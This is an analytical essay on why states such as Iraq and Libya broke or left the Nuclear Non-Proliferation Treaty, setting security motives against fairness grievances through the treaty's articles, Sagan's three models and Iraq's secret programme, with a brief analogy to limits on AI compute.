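# Security motives and fairness grievances behind nuclear treaty violations and withdrawal

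## What does the treaty demand, and how can a violator's motive be known?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968 and has been in force since 1970, and nearly every state belongs to it. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China are nuclear-weapon states and may have nuclear weapons. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state and has promised never to acquire such weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the nuclear work of the non-nuclear-weapon states.

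Iraq, Libya and Iran hid nuclear work from the IAEA while they were members of the treaty. North Korea also hid work, and in 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty. One explanation is that these governments had a security motive: they feared attack or overthrow, or wanted protection from retaliation if they attacked others. A competing explanation is that they had a fairness grievance: they resented rules that restrict weak states more than strong ones. Each motive calls for a different remedy. A government that fears attack may accept protection or a truce, but these do little for a government that objects to its place in the treaty. Anyone designing limits on AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI systems, faces the same uncertainty about motives, because such limits would also let some states or firms hold what others may not.

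### The bargain in the treaty's text

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has eleven articles. Article II contains the central promise. Each non-nuclear-weapon state undertakes not to receive nuclear weapons or control over them, not to manufacture or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek or receive help in making them. This wording is broad enough that a state can violate Article II by seeking help, years before it has an explosive device.

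Article III also requires non-nuclear-weapon states, but not nuclear-weapon states, to accept safeguards. These are the declarations, measurements and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. They cover all nuclear material in peaceful nuclear activities on a state's territory or under its control anywhere.

In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. Parties must exercise this right in conformity with Articles I and II. The treaty does not mention enrichment, the process that raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, although the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. A state can therefore hedge by building the ability to make a weapon quickly, without deciding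 to make one, and still comply with the treaty's text as long as it declares the work.

Non-nuclear-weapon states quote Article VI more often than any other clause when they criticize the five nuclear-weapon states. It commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but it includes no deadline and no provision for inspectors.

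Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, which first tested in 1964, qualified, but India, which first tested in 1974, did not, and no later test can change that. Members could in theory amend the rule, but Article VIII requires a majority that includes all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Article X called for a conference after twenty-five years to decide on the treaty's extension. On 11 May 1995 the parties made the treaty permanent, and with it the two-tier structure, which divides members into classes with different rights and duties.

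Governments have never agreed on the terms of the treaty's bargain. *Nuclear Collisions* (Miller, Al-Assad and colleagues) describes a common view in Western capitals that the treaty's purpose is to stop the spread of weapons and the rest is secondary. Many non-nuclear-weapon states instead see a bargain with three equal parts, in which they gave up the bomb in exchange for access to civil technology and a promise to end the discrimination between nuclear and non-nuclear states. They therefore see slow disarmament as close to a breach of contract, while those who hold the Western view see it as a disappointment.

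### Breaking the rules and leaving them

A state violates the NPT when it breaches its treaty or safeguards duties while remaining a member, whereas withdrawal is a lawful exit. Article X lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and must state what those events were. The departing government judges for itself whether its reasons suffice. Leaving does not undo an earlier breach, so a state can both violate the treaty and withdraw from it, as North Korea did.

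Violations vary in severity, and Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) describes one near the lower end. In March 2007 Iran stopped applying a rule that required it to submit the design of a new facility as soon as it decided to build one. The IAEA's legal adviser called Iran's failure to provide designs "inconsistent with" its obligations, but found it difficult to conclude that this alone amounted to non-compliance. The agency's Board of Governors makes that formal judgment. According to the Arms Control Association, the Board found Iran non-compliant in September 2005, citing "many failures and breaches" under Article XII.C of the agency's statute.

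Proving a breach of Article II is harder. According to the Congressional Research Service, IAEA director general Mohamed ElBaradei told the Board in February 2006 that the agency has limited legal authority to investigate possible weapons work with no link to nuclear material. An undeclared enrichment plant therefore proves that a state deceived its inspectors, but does not prove that it had decided to build a bomb. Even proof of that decision would not establish the state's motive.

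Violations were easier to hide in the treaty's first decades. Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* explains that for about twenty years inspectors in practice checked mainly declared material at declared sites, until Iraq's undeclared work came to light in 1991. NTI, an American research organisation on nuclear threats, lists that discovery and North Korea's hidden reprocessing facility among the reasons for the stronger inspection rules that followed. Reprocessing separates plutonium, which can be used in bombs, from used reactor fuel. A chronology by Security Council Report gives the dates on which the IAEA brought cases to the UN Security Council, and Kraglund's *Possible effects of the 2003 invasion of Iraq on the nuclear programs* (2014) covers the turning points of 2003 in a comparison of three programmes.

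| State | Joined | Hidden work | Discovery | Outcome | Source for discovery or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1969 | Undeclared uranium enrichment and weapons research | Inspectors uncovered it in 1991, after the Gulf War | IAEA referral to the Security Council, July 1991; inspectors dismantled the programme; Iraq remained a member | Arms Control Association; Security Council Report |
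| Iran | 1970 | Enrichment and other facilities that it had not reported | An exile group named sites in August 2002 | Non-compliance findings in September 2005 and June 2025; still a member, but almost all inspection stopped after the US and Israeli attacks of February 2026 | Congressional Research Service |
| Libya | 1975 | Purchases from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan | Libya announced the programme's end on 19 December 2003 | Gave up the programme and remained a member | Kraglund |
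| North Korea | 1985 | Plutonium separation | Inspectors found discrepancies in 1992 | IAEA referral, April 1993; announced withdrawal on 10 January 2003; first nuclear test in 2006 | Security Council Report; Kraglund |

### Three kinds of complaint

Complaints about the treaty concern unequal status, selective enforcement and unkept promises. Tannenwald (2013), in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, lists four grievances of the non-nuclear-weapon states, two of them about status. One is that nuclear protection is uneven, since some states own the weapons, other NATO members rely on their allies' weapons, and the rest must rely on law and morality. The other is that inspections cover all the nuclear facilities of non-nuclear-weapon states but only a tiny fraction of those in the five nuclear-weapon states, which volunteer them for inspection. By contrast, the treaties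 on chemical and biological weapons apply the same bans to all parties.

Tannenwald's remaining two points concern the promises of disarmament and access to peaceful technology. The IAEA monitors non-proliferation and the Security Council enforces it, but no institution monitors or enforces disarmament, and the nuclear powers have rejected proposals to create one. The right to peaceful technology has narrowed in practice. Suppliers now press buyers to forgo enrichment and reprocessing, and the United Arab Emirates agreed to do so in a 2009 deal with the United States. Yet at least eighteen countries, most of them rich, were already enriching uranium when Tannenwald wrote. An Egyptian ambassador complained that his region had been "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized".

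The charge of broken promises is open to dispute on disarmament in general, because Article VI requires negotiation but sets no date, and because the United States and Russia have cut their stockpiles far below Cold War levels. The charge is stronger where the promise was specific. At the 2000 review conference, the nuclear-weapon states accepted thirteen steps towards disarmament, but in 2005 the United States and others declined to acknowledge them as an obligation. The 2010 review conference agreed on a meeting in 2012 about a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, but in November 2012 American officials announced that it would not take place on time.

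Selective enforcement means applying the rules strictly to some states and leniently to others in a similar position. Tannenwald does not list it as a separate grievance among the four, but she returns to it throughout. Her main example is the nuclear agreement that the United States negotiated with India between 2005 and 2008. India had never joined the NPT and kept its nuclear weapons, yet it gained access to civil nuclear trade. To allow this, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, waived its own guidelines. Israel is also nuclear-armed and outside the treaty, yet the United States protects it diplomatically, while Iran, a member, is treated harshly.

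Comparing Iran with India and Israel is legally weak because India and Israel never made the Article II promise and so could not break it, whereas Iran did make it. Treaty members are more comparable with one another. South Korean leaders asked why Washington let Japan enrich and reprocess but refused to let South Korea do the same. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Goldschmidt asked whether South Korea and Egypt had been in non-compliance in 2004 and 2005 and, if so, why nobody reported them to the Security Council. The scale of the lapses and how fully each government co-operated may provide good answers. But Goldschmidt complained that the IAEA had never settled what "non-compliance" means, and without an agreed definition a government cannot show that it treats like cases alike.

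Critics whom Tannenwald cites dismiss these grievances as "a cynical rationalization" for seeking dangerous capabilities. She replies that states with no interest in the bomb voice the same grievances. That is a good argument that the grievances are sincere, but it does not show that they make any state cheat. Her own evidence is mostly about the reluctance of law-abiding members to accept further duties.

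### Sagan's three models, and what "security" covers

*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996), the usual starting point for questions of motive, challenges a near-consensus that states seek the bomb when they face a serious military threat and otherwise do without. Sagan calls this consensus the security model. On this model, because no world government protects states, a state whose rival goes nuclear must build its own weapons or find a nuclear ally. The NPT then works by reassurance. Each state would like to be the only nuclear power in its region, but since that is unlikely to last, it abstains as long as its neighbours do.

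His domestic politics model attributes weapons programmes to groups within the state that gain from them, including nuclear laboratories, parts of the armed forces and politicians. In this model, foreign threats are opportunities for people who already wanted the programme. His main case is India, which ran no crash programme after China tested a bomb in 1964 and did not test its own until 1974. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi consulted a small circle of advisers and scientists when she approved the test, and her defence minister reportedly heard about it only ten days beforehand. Her public support was at a low point after a recession and riots, but rose by a third within a month of the test.

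The norms model treats nuclear weapons as symbols of what a modern or powerful state should have, much like a national airline. Sagan interprets the French bomb this way, as a replacement for lost imperial standing. He also argues that the NPT reversed the symbolism, so that by the 1990s a new nuclear state would have been grouped with Iraq and North Korea. Ukraine, which had more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil at independence, had given them all up by June 1996.

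None of the three models is based on fairness, but they differ on how much the disarmament promises in Article VI matter. In the security model, these promises are "sops to public opinion", and keeping them would change little because each state's security would stay the same. The domestic politics model gives them some influence, because a country's pro-bomb faction can use every broken promise as an argument. The norms model gives them more influence, because the belief that possession is illegitimate will weaken if other states come to think the nuclear powers are backsliding. Grievance could therefore matter by strengthening a faction or weakening a norm, even if no leader builds a bomb out of indignation.

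Sagan concedes that the security model best explains the largest number of cases, and he does not dispute that it explains Iraq and Libya. Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, goes further and argues that domestic and normative pressures themselves reflect underlying security concerns. That may be right, but if every such pressure counts as a security concern, no evidence could count against the security model. Sagan's counter-examples also do not include any treaty member that broke its commitments. France tested before the treaty existed, India never joined, and South Africa joined after it had dismantled its weapons.

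"Security" needs dividing before it can explain much. Sagan mostly has in mind a state answering a rival's nuclear weapons, and he leaves to a footnote the distinction between defence against conventional attack, with Israel as his best example, and coercion, with Iraq and possibly North Korea. Three motives deserve separate treatment. A government that wants deterrence fears an attack on its country, and a credible ally or a weaker enemy should reduce its interest in the bomb. One that wants cover for attack plans to fight or coerce a neighbour and expects its own bomb to hold back retaliation or outside intervention. A protective guarantee would not satisfy it, since protection is not what it lacks. Rulers who seek regime survival fear that a foreign enemy will remove them, even if nobody covets their territory. What they need is a promise from that enemy, and they might trade a weapons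 programme for one they believed. (Fear of an election or a coup at home belongs with domestic politics.)

### Five tests of motive

Sagan's warning about evidence applies to every explanation, including grievance. Accounts of nuclear decisions rely on what leaders said afterwards, when they had reason to present their choices as serving the national interest, and on threats that happened to arise at about the right time. Historians too often start from the decision and work back to the threat that "must" have caused it, and they could just as easily work back to an insult. Researchers can avoid this by stating in advance what each explanation predicts.

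| Test | Security motive | Fairness grievance | Domestic interests or prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did leaders say in private? | They discuss enemies, war plans or overthrow | They discuss discrimination and broken promises even without an audience | They discuss budgets, rivals at home or national standing |
| What happened just before the decision? | A war, a threat or a rival's nuclear advance | An exemption for another state, a denied right or a failed conference | A change of government, a slump in support or a laboratory's success |
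| Whom was the weapon for? | A particular enemy, with delivery systems to match | Nobody in particular; equal possession is the point | Nobody, or a target that planners chose later |
| What concession would have changed the decision? | A guarantee, a disarmed rival or a promise to leave the regime alone | Equal rules, real disarmament or recognition of a right | Money, jobs or status from another source |
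| Did similar states act alike? | Yes, if they faced similar threats | Yes, if they had similar complaints | Yes, if similar factions or ambitions prevailed |

Private statements deserve the most weight because the treaty shapes what governments say in public. Article X requires a departing state to cite its supreme interests, so its withdrawal letter will suggest fear whatever its true reason. A violator that stays in the treaty has reason to claim that it is exercising its rights. Iran, as Langenbach notes, denied any intention of making weapons and cited Article IV. But private records are incomplete. South Africa burned the documents on its nuclear decisions before it disclosed its programme, and Gandhi gave her scientists no reason for approving the 1974 test. Leaders also speak for effect in front of subordinates. The private record is much fuller for Iraq, whose files American forces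 captured in 2003, than for North Korea.

Timing can rule out an explanation more easily than it can establish one. President F. W. de Klerk said in 1993 that South Africa had needed a deterrent against Soviet expansion, especially after the Cuban build-up in Angola from 1975. But Sagan points out that preliminary research began in 1971 and that the prime minister approved building explosive devices in 1974, before that build-up. French accounts that blame the Suez humiliation of 1956 have the same problem, since the crucial decisions date from December 1954 and May 1955. In 2003, the year the United States invaded Iraq, North Korea announced its withdrawal, Iran suspended enrichment and Libya renounced its programme. But North Korea acted two months before the invasion, so at most the approach of war could have influenced it. Kraglund weighs other causes for each state, including sanctions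 and diplomacy, and still finds that realism, the theory behind the security model, explains nearly everything. That finding is less surprising because he chose realism as his main framework at the outset and set domestic factors aside.

War plans, missile ranges and the design of the weapon show the intended target. South Africa's first device was too large for an aircraft to deliver, and the armed forces had no say in its design, which fits a program driven by scientists and mining interests better than one driven by generals preparing for war. The same evidence helps distinguish between security motives. Plans to hold a bomb in reserve against invasion suggest deterrence, while plans for a conventional offensive shielded by a bomb suggest cover for attack.

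Concessions are harder to judge, since most of the evidence concerns offers that nobody made. What a government accepted or refused is better evidence of its motive than the terms it said it would accept. After the Chinese test, Indian officials turned down the idea of bilateral guarantees from a nuclear power, which counts against the view that India was motivated simply by fear of China. India has also said that it would join the NPT if the nuclear-weapon states bound themselves to a timetable for disarmament, but it could say so safely because it knew they would not. A demand for fairness did determine a real decision in 1995, when Arab states allowed the permanent extension of the treaty without a vote in return for a resolution calling on all states in the Middle East to join. That demand governed their diplomacy, but it is little evidence of whether such a concession would have stopped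 a secret programme.

Single-country histories tend not to check a proposed motive against other countries that shared it. As Sagan observes, West Germany, Italy, Sweden and several others faced a Soviet threat at least as grave as the one France faced, but only France built a bomb. The same reasoning applies to unequal status. Every non-nuclear-weapon state has the same inferior position under Article IX, and the great majority have kept their promise, so that position cannot by itself explain why a few did not. Threats and selective enforcement do vary from state to state, so both remain possible explanations. Statistical studies apply this reasoning to many countries at once.

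Whether a state opposed the treaty in 1968 is a poor guide to its motive for a later violation. The UN General Assembly approved the text on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to the reprint in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). The voting record printed by the IAEA shows India, Brazil and Argentina abstaining, but does not list Iraq, Iran or Libya among the opponents, abstainers or absentees. (North Korea was not yet a UN member.) The later violators evidently had not objected at the time. But revolutions or coups replaced all three governments within about a decade, so the vote is not evidence of what Saddam Hussein, Muammar Gaddafi or Ayatollah Khomeini thought of the treaty's bargain.

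Secrecy is also hard to reconcile with the fairness explanation. A government that wants to protest against an unjust rule has reason to do it openly, as India did by staying out of the treaty, because nobody can recognise a hidden centrifuge as a protest. But officials who want a weapon for other reasons may find it easier to deceive inspectors if they regard the rules as a fraud. Their private complaints about injustice would then be sincere, yet removing the injustice would leave their original reason for the programme in place.

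A government can also fear and resent the same thing. Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, objected to India's exemption from the suppliers' rules as "discriminatory", and in the same statement said that the exemption would widen the gap in bomb material between the two countries and harm Pakistan's security. Arab complaints about Israel also express both motives. One way to distinguish them is to imagine that the rival disarmed while the five nuclear-weapon states kept their arsenals. A government that feared the rival would relax, while one that resented the two-tier structure would keep objecting. Another way is to look for complaints about exemptions for distant, harmless states, since fear cannot explain those complaints. If a government objects only to its enemy's privileges, both motives explain its objections equally well, and the evidence has to come from what its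 leaders said in private and which offers they accepted.

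## Why did Iraq build a secret weapons programme while inside the treaty?

Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons chiefly because of Israel. In private, he sometimes said a bomb would deter Israel and Iran from attacking Iraq, and at other times that it would let Arab armies fight a long war against Israel without facing a nuclear response. Iraq stayed in the NPT throughout, apparently because membership helped hide the weapons programme. There is also evidence of resentment, mostly over Israel being free to have nuclear weapons when Iraq was not.

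### The captured records

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces captured several thousand hours of recordings of Saddam with his ministers, generals and visitors. *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (Woods, Palkki and colleagues, 2010) translates a sample of them. The people in the room probably assumed that Saddam was recording them, but they had no reason to expect that outsiders would ever listen. In January 1981, after a confusing series of calls with his commanders, Saddam told his staff to record all telephone conversations, and far more tapes survive from after that date.

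The archive has large gaps, especially on weapons. Iraqi officials spent the twelve years before the invasion hiding or destroying papers on nuclear, chemical and biological work, including purely historical ones, in case UN inspectors mistook them for current plans. No index survives to show what is missing. Woods and colleagues started from summaries of more than 7,000 audio files, found about 2,300 in which Saddam played a significant part, and published extracts from 87.

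Saddam's statements deserve more trust than those of the other speakers. In a 2010 discussion summarised by The Washington Institute, the historian Amatzia Baram said that Saddam's advisers thought their survival depended on never giving him bad news. Their agreement with him is therefore weak evidence. Saddam had less to fear from speaking openly, and he made the important decisions himself. He also held many false beliefs, including that the United States had organised the Iranian revolution, but these matter less in a study of motive than in a history of events.

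### A bomb as cover for war

On 27 March 1979 Saddam, who was still vice-president but already ran the country, met senior members of the ruling Baath Party to discuss the peace treaty Egypt had just signed with Israel. In a recording of the meeting, he describes a future war on the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured from Syria in 1967. Iraq would fight beside Syria and perhaps Jordan, for twelve months instead of a few days, and should plan to lose 50,000 men. He wanted a slow advance that held every metre it gained, but he cared even more about the cheering it would set off across the Arab world.

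Israel's nuclear weapons were an obstacle to this plan. Saddam proposed to press "our Soviet friends" for a single weapon, which Iraq would hold back unless Israel attacked civilian targets in Iraq or Syria. He expected this threat to Israel's cities to keep the fighting conventional, which would "guarantee the long war that is destructive to our enemy". He did not think one bomb would restrain the United States. If his troops came within sight of the Sea of Galilee and Washington threatened a nuclear strike, he would halt, keep the ground and wait for circumstances to change.

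According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?*, Saddam had made the same argument to military officials in June 1978. He told them that if Israel threatened a nuclear strike and the Arabs "do not have the atom, they will stop", but that if they had a bomb, the conventional armies could fight on. Brands and Palkki (2011), in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, conclude from such records that his interest in nuclear weapons "revolved around offensive objectives", although he also thought a bomb would make Iraq safer. They say the case challenges the common assumption that states seek the bomb mainly for defence.

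There are reasons to discount the speech of March 1979. Saddam said that the war would not come within five years, and in 1980 he attacked Iran instead. He never worked out how Iraq would supply an army on the Golan or why Israel would not treat an attack there as a threat to its existence. Egypt's peace with Israel had also left the leadership of the Arab world open, so he had reason to appear bold in front of colleagues.

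But I find it hard to dismiss the 1979 plan as talk, because Saddam later acted on much the same reasoning. During the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq fired about 40 conventionally armed missiles at Israel. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Saddam had predicted that Israel would reply only with conventional missiles, because Iraq could answer anything worse with chemical warheads. He was under attack from an American-led coalition rather than fighting the war of liberation he had imagined, but he was still relying on one kind of weapon to limit retaliation for using another. Raad Hamdani, an officer who became one of his more trusted subordinates, also recalled that Saddam often spoke confidently of eliminating Israel.

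### Deterrence and Arab leadership

In late 1981, a few months after Israel bombed Iraq's main reactor, Saddam spoke about the bomb in a very different tone. The recording, which Woods and colleagues also print, begins with the housing minister reporting that his ministry has finished 35 shelters for 1,500 people each. Saddam wants enough gas masks for every Iraqi. He predicts that an enemy will one day attack Baghdad with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and that Israel will teach Iran how to use the last two. He says even the threat of a nuclear attack could be used to blackmail the Arabs. He calls a deterrent a form of protection and denies that it would be a hostile act.

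Saddam also recalled that in early 1979 Iraq had asked friendly countries for a type of weapon that would make Israel hesitate to bomb Iraqi oil and industry. Around the same time, he told his colleagues to press Moscow for a single weapon to support an invasion to win back the Golan. If both remarks concern the same request, he either wanted the weapon for two purposes or changed his account of its purpose after Israel attacked Iraq. A guarantee against Israeli attack might have eased the fear he expressed in 1981, but it would not have helped him regain the Golan.

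Former insiders disagree about the intended target. In *Saddam Hussein's Nuclear Vision*, Cigar (2011) quotes the nuclear scientist Imad Khadduri, who said the weapons were mainly meant to deter Israel. Khadduri said officials confirmed this in meetings held while Iranian rockets were landing nearby. Another scientist, Asad al-Khafaji, thought Saddam meant to use them against Iran, the Gulf states and even Iraqi dissidents. A former head of military intelligence said Iran's nuclear programme had spurred Iraq's. Cigar concludes that both Israel and Iran mattered, which seems right. None of the three men cited unequal treaty rules as a reason.

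Saddam also wanted a bomb for prestige. He thought it would display Iraq's technical progress and support its claim to lead the Arabs, and he promised the programme's director, Jafar Dhia Jafar, a solid gold statue if he succeeded. Tariq Aziz, one of his longest-serving ministers, said that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons to secure his legacy as well as to compete with hostile neighbours. Baram added a domestic motive, to show army officers that Saddam was in charge. These aims are difficult to separate from the plan for war, since a victory over Israel was the surest way to win the Arab leadership he wanted.

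### From Osirak to the crash programme

Iraq's nuclear work made little progress until 1973, when Saddam took over the country's atomic energy committee. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Iraq then asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, and in 1975 it agreed to supply Osirak, a research reactor much less suited to making plutonium for weapons.

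Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made ranged from about 1 kilogram a year (the CIA) to 8 (Israel), and the Iraqis expected about 2. A bomb needs at least 5 kilograms. Iraq would also have had to hide the work from French technicians, who were always on site. By one estimate, diverting enough plutonium for a single weapon would have taken some 1,200 movements of radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. France could have cut off the fuel as soon as it noticed.

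On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it had begun to operate. According to Country Studies, IAEA officials pointed out at the time that Iraq's reactor was under safeguards, while Israel kept inspectors away from its own reactor at Dimona. On 19 June, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in a resolution that noted Israel "has not adhered to" the NPT, as quoted in the Libertarian Institute's *Lessons Unlearned from Israel's Bombing of Iraq's Osirak Reactor*.

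In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar, whom he had held in prison since 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition, and told him to build a weapon in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures come from Jafar and from Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist whom a former co-author accused of exaggerating his experiences, so they are more reliable evidence that the programme grew than of how much it grew. The programme also grew during the eight-year war with Iran, which gave Saddam a second reason to spend more.

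France declined to rebuild Osirak, and Iraqi scientists turned to enriching uranium. They worked on gas centrifuges, with technology from West Germany, and on electromagnetic isotope separation, which uses large magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight. In 1985 they also began planning a secret reactor, but never got beyond theoretical studies. By August 1990 they had one working centrifuge and a plan for 1,000 more.

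In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, and Saddam's government ordered a crash programme to build a nuclear weapon. Iraq already held about 26 kilograms of highly enriched reactor fuel, which it had declared to the IAEA. Twelve kilograms, supplied by France, were enriched enough for a weapon. The scientists planned to build about 50 centrifuges to enrich the other 14 to the same level. Some UN inspectors later thought the programme could have produced a device by mid-1991, but Reiter doubts it, since Iraq still had to build the centrifuges and solve several problems of weapon design.

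The crash programme is the clearest sign in Iraq's conduct that it wanted a bomb as cover for aggression. Wafiq al-Samarrai, head of military intelligence during the Gulf War, said in an interview cited by Woods and colleagues that Saddam hoped to stall until he had nuclear weapons and could use them to deter an attempt to retake Kuwait. Saddam would have called that defence, but the territory he wanted to defend was territory he had just seized.

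After its defeat, Iraq accepted the Security Council's ceasefire terms on 6 April 1991 and then tried to hide the whole programme. Officials stripped the magnetic separation equipment from Tuwaitha and Tarmiya and refused the IAEA access to the places where they had hidden it. According to an IAEA report reproduced by FAS, an American research group, Iraq revised its declaration on 7 July, after a confrontation with inspectors at Falluja, but still denied that it had meant to develop and produce weapons at the Al Atheer plant. The IAEA learned of the crash programme only in August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former supervisor of the weapons programmes, defected and Iraq blamed him for withholding the information.

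### Did the strike create the programme?

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to argue that Israel's attack "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". She found that the attack also pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route, but that the country was close to having a weapon ten years later. She described the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife). If she is right, Iraq had a direct security motive, because it began serious weapons work in response to being bombed by an enemy.

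The opposing view is that Saddam had already decided to seek nuclear weapons before Israel's attack in June 1981, which only interrupted him. Khadduri claimed that the weapons programme began only after the attack. Reiter agrees that the attack made Saddam more determined, but calls Khadduri's claim "probably an overstatement". Several pieces of evidence for an earlier decision date from before the attack, but each has a weakness.

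| Date | Evidence that Saddam wanted a bomb | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | Iraq sought a reactor that was good at making plutonium | Reactors of this type can also generate electricity |
| September 1975 | Saddam publicly called the French deal the first step towards "an Arab atomic weapon" | He may have been boasting to an Arab audience |
| June 1978 | He told military officials that the Arabs "should have the atom" | He described no Iraqi programme |
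| March 1979 | He told party colleagues that Iraq needed one nuclear weapon | He wanted the Soviet Union to supply it |
| December 1979 | He ordered scientists to defy the NPT and build a weapon | Reiter's source is Hamza's disputed memoir |

Together, these show fairly convincingly that Saddam wanted a weapon years before the attack, but not that he had a programme that could have built one. In March 1981 he even turned down a secret offer of uranium, though only because he suspected an Israeli trap. The two accounts are therefore compatible, since Saddam already wanted a weapon and the attack gave him a reason to put thousands of people to work on it. The scientists' testimony needs some caution, because those who say they began weapons work only after June 1981 are also saying that they had kept to the treaty until then.

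Scholars also disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb. Jeremy Tamsett, whose case for the attack Reiter considers the best available, argued that Iraq had no weapon in 1991 because the loss of Osirak had forced it to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult. Reiter replies that inspectors and French technicians would have stopped Iraq from making plutonium at Osirak anyway, and that Iraqi scientists had not solved the weapon design problems that either material would have posed. He thinks the attack led Iraq to replace a reactor that outsiders could monitor with a secret programme. His argument assumes that inspectors and suppliers would have reacted firmly, and the IAEA later missed a much larger effort, although at sites Iraq had never declared.

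The invasion of Kuwait did more than the attack on Osirak to keep Saddam from getting a bomb. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) judges that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

### What Saddam and his scientists said about the treaty

Reiter reports one discussion of leaving the NPT, in which Jafar advised Saddam after the attack on Osirak to remain a member, because enemies would take withdrawal as proof of what Iraq was doing. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he said. Iraq could then let inspectors confirm that the reactor was in ruins while it worked on weapons elsewhere. The quotation comes second-hand, from a book by Shyam Bhatia and Daniel McGrory, but it fits what Iraq did and a remark by Hamza, who said that the loss of Osirak "relieved Saddam of any problems"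 with the treaty. Both men treated the treaty as an obstacle that had become useful for hiding the programme, and neither was interested in whether it was fair.

In his memoir, published in Norwegian in 2005, Jafar recalled Saddam asking after the attack why Israel was "allowed" to develop nuclear weapons when Iraq was not. Saddam then said that Iraq could not hold off Israeli aggression without a deterrent. His question was a grievance about selective enforcement, but the state that benefited had just bombed Iraq, so fear explains the remark equally well. On another occasion, Saddam claimed for the Arabs "the right to possess any weapon which their enemy has". This was a demand for parity with an enemy, which Israeli disarmament alone would have met.

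His officials showed little interest in the privileges of more distant states. In 1998 a journalist's question about Pakistan's nuclear tests gave Humam Abd al-Khaliq, a former head of Iraq's nuclear agency, an easy opening to complain about who may have the bomb. He replied, as Cigar quotes him, that Pakistan's weapons had nothing to do with the aims of the Arab nation, and turned at once to Israel's. (Pakistan is a fellow Muslim country, so he may have had no wish to criticise it.)

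In the recording from late 1981, Saddam came closest to complaining about the NPT's two-tier structure. He said that many superpowers wanted to cut Iraq down to size and he wanted Iraqis to live as the people of those countries live. This resentment of powerful states resembles what other non-nuclear-weapon states say about the treaty. But he was explaining why Iraq had enemies, and did not connect the point to the treaty or to the five states' right to nuclear weapons.

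In the published passages of that conversation, he talks about shelters, gas masks, Israeli strategy and the need for a deterrent, but not about the treaty. This is some evidence that the treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states was not an important reason for him to want a bomb, because he had good cause to mention it. Israel, which had nuclear weapons and had refused to join the treaty, had just destroyed his safeguarded reactor, and the IAEA had defended his record. No treaty member has had a much better case that the rules were unfair, and the colleagues he was speaking to would have agreed.

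The treaty's apparent absence from the wider archive is much weaker evidence. None of the transcript titles in the survey by Woods and colleagues mentions the NPT, but the survey prints extracts from only about 4 percent of the recordings in which Saddam played a significant part, chosen for what they showed about national security. A conversation about the treaty could be among the rest, or among the files that Iraq destroyed. The scientists are also of limited help, because they dealt mostly with technical questions and had little access to policymakers. The surviving tapes begin in late 1976, after Iraq had joined the treaty, started to consider nuclear weapons and signed the contract for Osirak.

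## Why did Libya buy the means to make a bomb, and why did it give them up?

Muammar Gaddafi first sought a nuclear weapon to gain standing in the Arab world and to offset Israel's arsenal. After American aircraft bombed one of his homes in 1986, he also wanted to deter the United States. He gave up the programme in December 2003, once he had some reason to believe that he could stay in power without it and that sanctions would end. The NPT was as unequal then as it had been when Libya ratified it in 1975, so resentment of the treaty does not explain the reversal well. Gaddafi did care about status, but he complained about it most loudly after he had disarmed.

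### From buying a bomb to buying a factory

Gaddafi took power in a coup in September 1969. In 1970 his deputy, Abdessalam Jalloud, tried to buy a nuclear weapon from China, according to Braut-Hegghammer's paper on Libya in *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich, 2013). China refused. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a study of American and British pressure on Libya, lists similar approaches to Pakistan in 1977 and India in 1978, which also failed. During the 1970s Libya gave Pakistan's nuclear programme between $100 million and $500 million for "full access" to it, but seems to have received only some scientific training.

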